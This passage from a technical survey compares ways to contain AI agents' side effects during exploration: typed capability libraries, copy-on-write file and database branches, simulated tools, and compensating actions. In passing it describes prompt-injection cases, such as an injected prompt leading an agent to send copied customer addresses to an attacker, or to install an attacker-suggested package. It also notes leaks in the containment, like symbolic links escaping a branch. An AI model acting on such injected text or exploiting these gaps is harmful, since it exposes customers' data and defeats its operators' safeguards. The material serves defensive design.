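The types also work only if the second model keeps no memory between calls. The agent can send it wrapped text and get a wrapped reply, or send plain text and get a plain one. If the model remembered the customer list from a wrapped call, the agent could ask for it in a plain call and read the answer. The compiler cannot check for this, so Odersky and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the system to prevent it.

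Library authors can also mark code as safe by hand with the annotation `@assumeSafe`. Scala's example is a function that caches its results. Safe mode would normally forbid the cache, so a person has to establish that the function is observationally pure. If a developer marks a lookup function as safe but forgets that it also saves a search history, the compiler will accept it inside `map`. Agents cannot use the annotation in their own code, so the risk comes from library authors.

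A false `@assumeSafe` does the same damage as a false read-only label on an MCP tool. But with TACIT, people have to vouch for much less, because they review the library once and the compiler checks every snippet that uses it.

### The cost of typed interfaces

Someone has to write that library. TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines, and the interface for a new area of work, such as airline bookings, adds a few hundred more. The interface is about as long as the tool descriptions it replaces, and much of it is routine. Writing the reusable part requires knowledge of capture checking, which is "still highly experimental and unstable", according to Scala's documentation.

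Reviewing existing libraries is harder. In Java, code that has a reference to one folder can get the folder above it, and eventually reach the whole disk. Mettler and colleagues had to find and block such operations by hand in Joe-E. They call this a substantial weakness of their approach, since a single oversight can undo the guarantee.

The compiler adds little delay. It checks a typical snippet in under a second, and *What's in the Box* (2025) found that capture checking took less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

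The effect on the agent's performance is less clear. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs. On a broader set of customer-service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 76% with LACUNA and 90% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point drop is considerable, though Zhao and colleagues call the result "on par". They suspect that models write weaker Scala than Python because their training included less Scala.

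For a single database migration, a restricted database role and a downloaded manual would probably give a company more protection for its effort than typed interfaces would. Typed interfaces make more sense for a company whose agents process confidential records every day, because it can reuse the same library for each job.

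## Exploring a copy instead of the original

Restricted database roles, read-only folders and typed interfaces all stop an agent from making changes. A harness can instead let the agent change a copy and then discard the copy. This suits exploration because an agent can answer some useful questions only by changing something. For example, tests that fail in a read-only folder because they need to write files can run in a copy. The harness also doesn't have to predict what each command will do, as long as the command can't reach anything outside the copy.

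### BranchFS and copy-on-write

Copying a whole project before every experiment would be slow. Copy-on-write avoids most of this work by letting the copy and the original share each file until someone changes it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies this method in BranchFS, a file system for agents on Linux. Each copy is a branch with its own storage area, which starts out empty. When the agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into that area and makes the change there. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS stores a marker that hides the original. The agent still sees the original of any file it hasn't changed or deleted.

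Suppose the developer wants to know which of three versions of a database library works with the shop's code. The harness forks the project, which creates three branches and makes the parent folder read-only while they exist. In each branch, an agent installs one version and runs the tests. If the tests pass first in the second branch, the harness can commit it, and BranchFS then applies that branch's deletions and changed files to the parent. To discard all the results, the harness can abort every branch, which leaves the parent unchanged.

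A commit also invalidates the sibling branches. They started from a version of the parent that is now out of date, so committing one of them later could overwrite the changes already committed. BranchFS therefore never has to merge two sets of changes, but it can't combine useful work from two branches.

A harness could create a branch before every command without a noticeable delay. On a laptop processor, creating one took between 292 and 317 microseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, while Wang and Zheng put the usual wait for a language model at 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Commits took longer with larger changes because BranchFS has to copy the changed files. They took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes, 0.5 for 100 KB and 2.1 for 1 MB. BranchFS read large files at 19% of normal speed, or 82% with a setting that bypasses it for unmodified files.

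BranchFS isolates files but not running programs, so a test in one branch could shut down a program that another branch is using. Wang and Zheng have designed but not yet implemented a Linux system call, `branch()`, to prevent this. It would start a separate group of processes for each branch, keep the groups from interfering with each other, and end each group when its branch commits or aborts.

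Some effects also reach outside the branch. Aborting it doesn't undo network requests, messages to other programs or actions by devices. A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can lead out of the branch, so an agent that writes through it may change an original file. Even reading an unmodified file may update its last-opened time, because the read opens the original.

Wang and Zheng suggest handling outside effects by holding each outgoing action until the commit and dropping it if the branch aborts. This could work for an email, but it can't work for a read, because the agent needs the answer before it can continue exploring.

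### Database branches

Databases can branch in much the same way. Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, keeps a log of every change and creates a branch by marking a point in that log. The branch shares all earlier data with the original. Dolt, another database, stores its data in a tree, so a new branch is little more than a pointer to the tree's root. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

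A branch would solve several of the shop's problems. If the agent runs an hour-long count there, the query locks only the branch's orders table, so the checkout keeps working. If it calls `nextval`, it uses up an order number in the branch, where no customer will see it.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) tested how well current systems support agents that branch often. No system could complete all five workloads within the two-hour limit for each. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. These limitations matter for an agent that tries a thousand variants, but hardly for a migration that needs three or four branches.

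A replica is a second server that continually receives changes from the original. It is usually more up to date than a branch, which makes it a good place to count orders. But PostgreSQL's standby replicas reject writes, so the agent could not rehearse the migration on one.

Getting results back from a copy is harder with databases than with files. Neon has no merge operation, so after a successful trial the developer would run the tested script again on the production database. Replit's agent can change only a development database, and publishing then applies the changes in table structure to the production database. Publishing doesn't copy triggers, which are code that a database runs automatically when data change. A migration that depends on a new trigger could therefore pass its tests and then fail in production.

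### A trial migration with one outside call

Suppose some of the shop's old orders lack a postcode, which the new vendor's system requires. The agent creates a branch of the production database and runs a trial migration there. Its script converts the tables and sends each incomplete address to an online service, which returns the postcode and charges one cent per lookup. After 20,000 lookups, the script fails on an unexpected date format, and the agent discards the branch.

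The converted rows disappear, and the production database is unchanged. But the shop owes $200, and the address service may have 20,000 customers' addresses in its logs. When the agent tries again on a fresh branch, the script buys the postcodes again because the agent threw away the ones it had already bought.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of repetition with payments in *ACRFence*. Their agent made a transfer through a simulated bank and then returned to a state saved before the transfer. It paid twice in all ten of these runs, while ten runs without the return produced no duplicate payments. The bank would have recognised an exact repeat, but the model wrote a new reference number each time.

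The general rule is that discarding a copy undoes an effect only if everything the effect touches lies inside the copied boundary. If *E* is the set of things that a step changes and people it informs, and *K* is the set of things that the harness has copied, the condition is

*E* ⊆ *K*.

The converted rows meet this condition. The lookups don't, because *E* includes the service's bill, its logs and anyone who reads them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, similarly count a change as fully reversible only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on it. They also require that someone has recorded the earlier state in full and that the agent has the authority to restore it.

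### Finding the boundary

A harness can easily copy too little. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a Python program with an open database connection. If the harness copies only the program, the copy is still connected to the original database, so experiments in the copy change real data. The shop's configuration file poses the same danger, because a BranchFS branch would include its production database settings. The harness has to point the copied settings at the database branch and block connections to production.

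Copying more of the computer reduces these mistakes. StateFork, described in DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026), saves an agent's whole working session before the agent tries one fix and restores it before the agent tries another. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five tools that save and restore agents, using 347 tasks for each. LangGraph saves the agent's conversation and progress but not its project files, and in 300 runs it failed to restore something that later steps relied on. E2B saves a whole sandbox, including its memory, and had no such failures. But in 55 of its runs, the restored agent relied on something outside the sandbox that had changed since the save.

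Across all five tools, only 40 of the 1,735 runs left an outside effect that the restored agent no longer knew about. This is only slightly reassuring, because in most tasks the agent worked with local files or in a simulated environment and had little opportunity to affect anyone else.

A snapshot on the shop's side can't include the address service, because that is an outside service. Ang and colleagues write that either outside services would have to offer versions that an agent can branch, or the harness would have to approximate those services with recorded or simulated answers.

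### Recorded and simulated answers

Recorded answers are reliable as long as the agent asks the same questions. If the harness had saved the postcodes outside the branch, the second trial could have reused them without requesting them again. A saved web page is also safe to open, because no server acts on the request, but its search box won't work and it may be out of date.

A harness could also use an artificial website. *WebForge* (2026) describes a system that adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays to test sites containing images and text from real ones. Such sites are good for testing an agent's skill, but a developer can't use them to find out how large a file the actual vendor accepts.

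A language model can make up answers to questions that nobody has recorded. ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, used a model to imitate tools in safety tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 31.2% false positive rate for it and notes that more realistic tests consistently find more unsafe behaviour. WebDreamer applied the idea to web browsing. According to *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), it helped an agent choose its next step by using a world model, a program that predicts what an action will lead to.

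Recent results on how accurately simulations match real tools are mixed. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared two ways of simulating 14 tools from the office application Lark. Simulations built from the tools' observed behaviour matched the real responses about three times as closely as those built from documentation alone. Building from observed behaviour helps only if someone can first try out the real tool safely.

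*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could predict the results of single tool calls. Each model received the current data and the tool's code, which is more than an agent would normally know about an outside service. The models predicted the resulting data correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something (19% to 25% with step-by-step reasoning switched on).

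The test was strict, because one wrong field made the whole prediction wrong, and some fields held clock times that no model could predict. Newer models may also do better. But the high score for harmless calls is weak evidence that a model can recognise them, since many models also predicted no change for calls that altered five or more fields. A simulator that makes this error would miss the side effects that matter most to an exploring agent.

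The errors can also be invisible to an agent that sees only the tool's reply. For calls that changed at least three fields, four of the models often got the reply exactly right but the data wrong.

Simulation can also make a plan look better than it is. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compared web agents in a simulated web and a real browser. Depending on the version of the agent, 35.6% to 51.8% of attempts succeeded only in the simulation, and 0.9% to 2.4% succeeded only in the browser. Stricter scoring in the browser may explain part of this gap. A simulated run can help an agent reject a bad idea with little effort, but a successful one is poor evidence that a database migration will work.

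### Stale data, leaks and contaminated results

A copy starts to go out of date as soon as the harness makes it. The shop keeps taking orders, and a colleague may add a column that the agent's script doesn't handle. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) presents a database that can move a branch's starting point to the latest version of the original, so the agent doesn't have to start over. Whoever runs the final migration should still repeat the main checks on current data.

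Copied data are as sensitive as the originals. Ang and colleagues distinguish the safety of a system's state, which branching protects, from the safety of its data, which needs separate rules about where information may go. An injected prompt can still lead the agent to send customers' addresses from a branch to an attacker. A forgotten branch may also keep the details of a customer who has asked the shop to delete them. The shop can replace names and addresses with invented ones before the agent starts, though this may remove the odd values that the trial is supposed to find.

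Committing a branch copies its mistakes and malicious changes to the original. If the agent installed `table-precheck` in a file branch because of the attacker's tip, a commit would copy the package into the developer's project. Testing the branch first wouldn't prevent this, because the package works as described. During exploration, the harness can avoid this by always discarding the branch and keeping only the agent's report.

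An attacker's advice can still reach the plan through the report or through anything the agent remembers after a rollback. For example, the rollback tool in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) restores an earlier state but keeps a lesson from the failed attempt, and an attacker's text could influence that lesson.

### Compensating afterwards

If an agent has to work on the original, the harness can try to reverse its actions later. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to the Saga pattern of 1987, in which each step of a long job has a compensating step, such as cancelling a booking that was made. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies it to agents by logging their actions and reversing them, starting with the latest, without relying on the model's reasoning.

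Compensation can reverse effects on outside services that no copy includes, but other people may see or act on an effect before the harness reverses it. Compensation can also destroy other people's work. Neon lets a platform restore an old snapshot onto the production database, which would remove any orders customers had placed since the snapshot. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, dropping a table that an agent had created made a database look exactly as it did before, but erased a row someone else had added to the table.

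Some actions have no compensating step. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines compensation with holding actions back. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately and cancels them if a later step fails, but holds the email until the whole job succeeds. In a test with 1,000 emails, it sent all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. Holding the email back depends on someone having correctly classified the email tool as irreversible.

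For exploration, the choice is mostly between a copy and compensation, because the harness can't hold back a read until the end.

| Effect during exploration | With a disposable copy | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| A test empties the orders table | Only the copy loses its orders | The shop needs a backup and may lose newer orders |
| Opening an email marks it as read | Only the copied mailbox changes | The harness can mark it as unread |
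| The sender gets a read receipt | The receipt escapes unless the harness blocks it | Nobody can make the sender forget it |
| An address service charges for a lookup | The charge remains | The shop can ask for a refund |

Compensation also requires a record of what happened. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, finds that few systems keep the records needed to trace a bad decision to its effects, and even fewer can reverse outside effects. The side effects of reads are especially easy to miss, because a harness designed as if reads were harmless is unlikely to log what they change.
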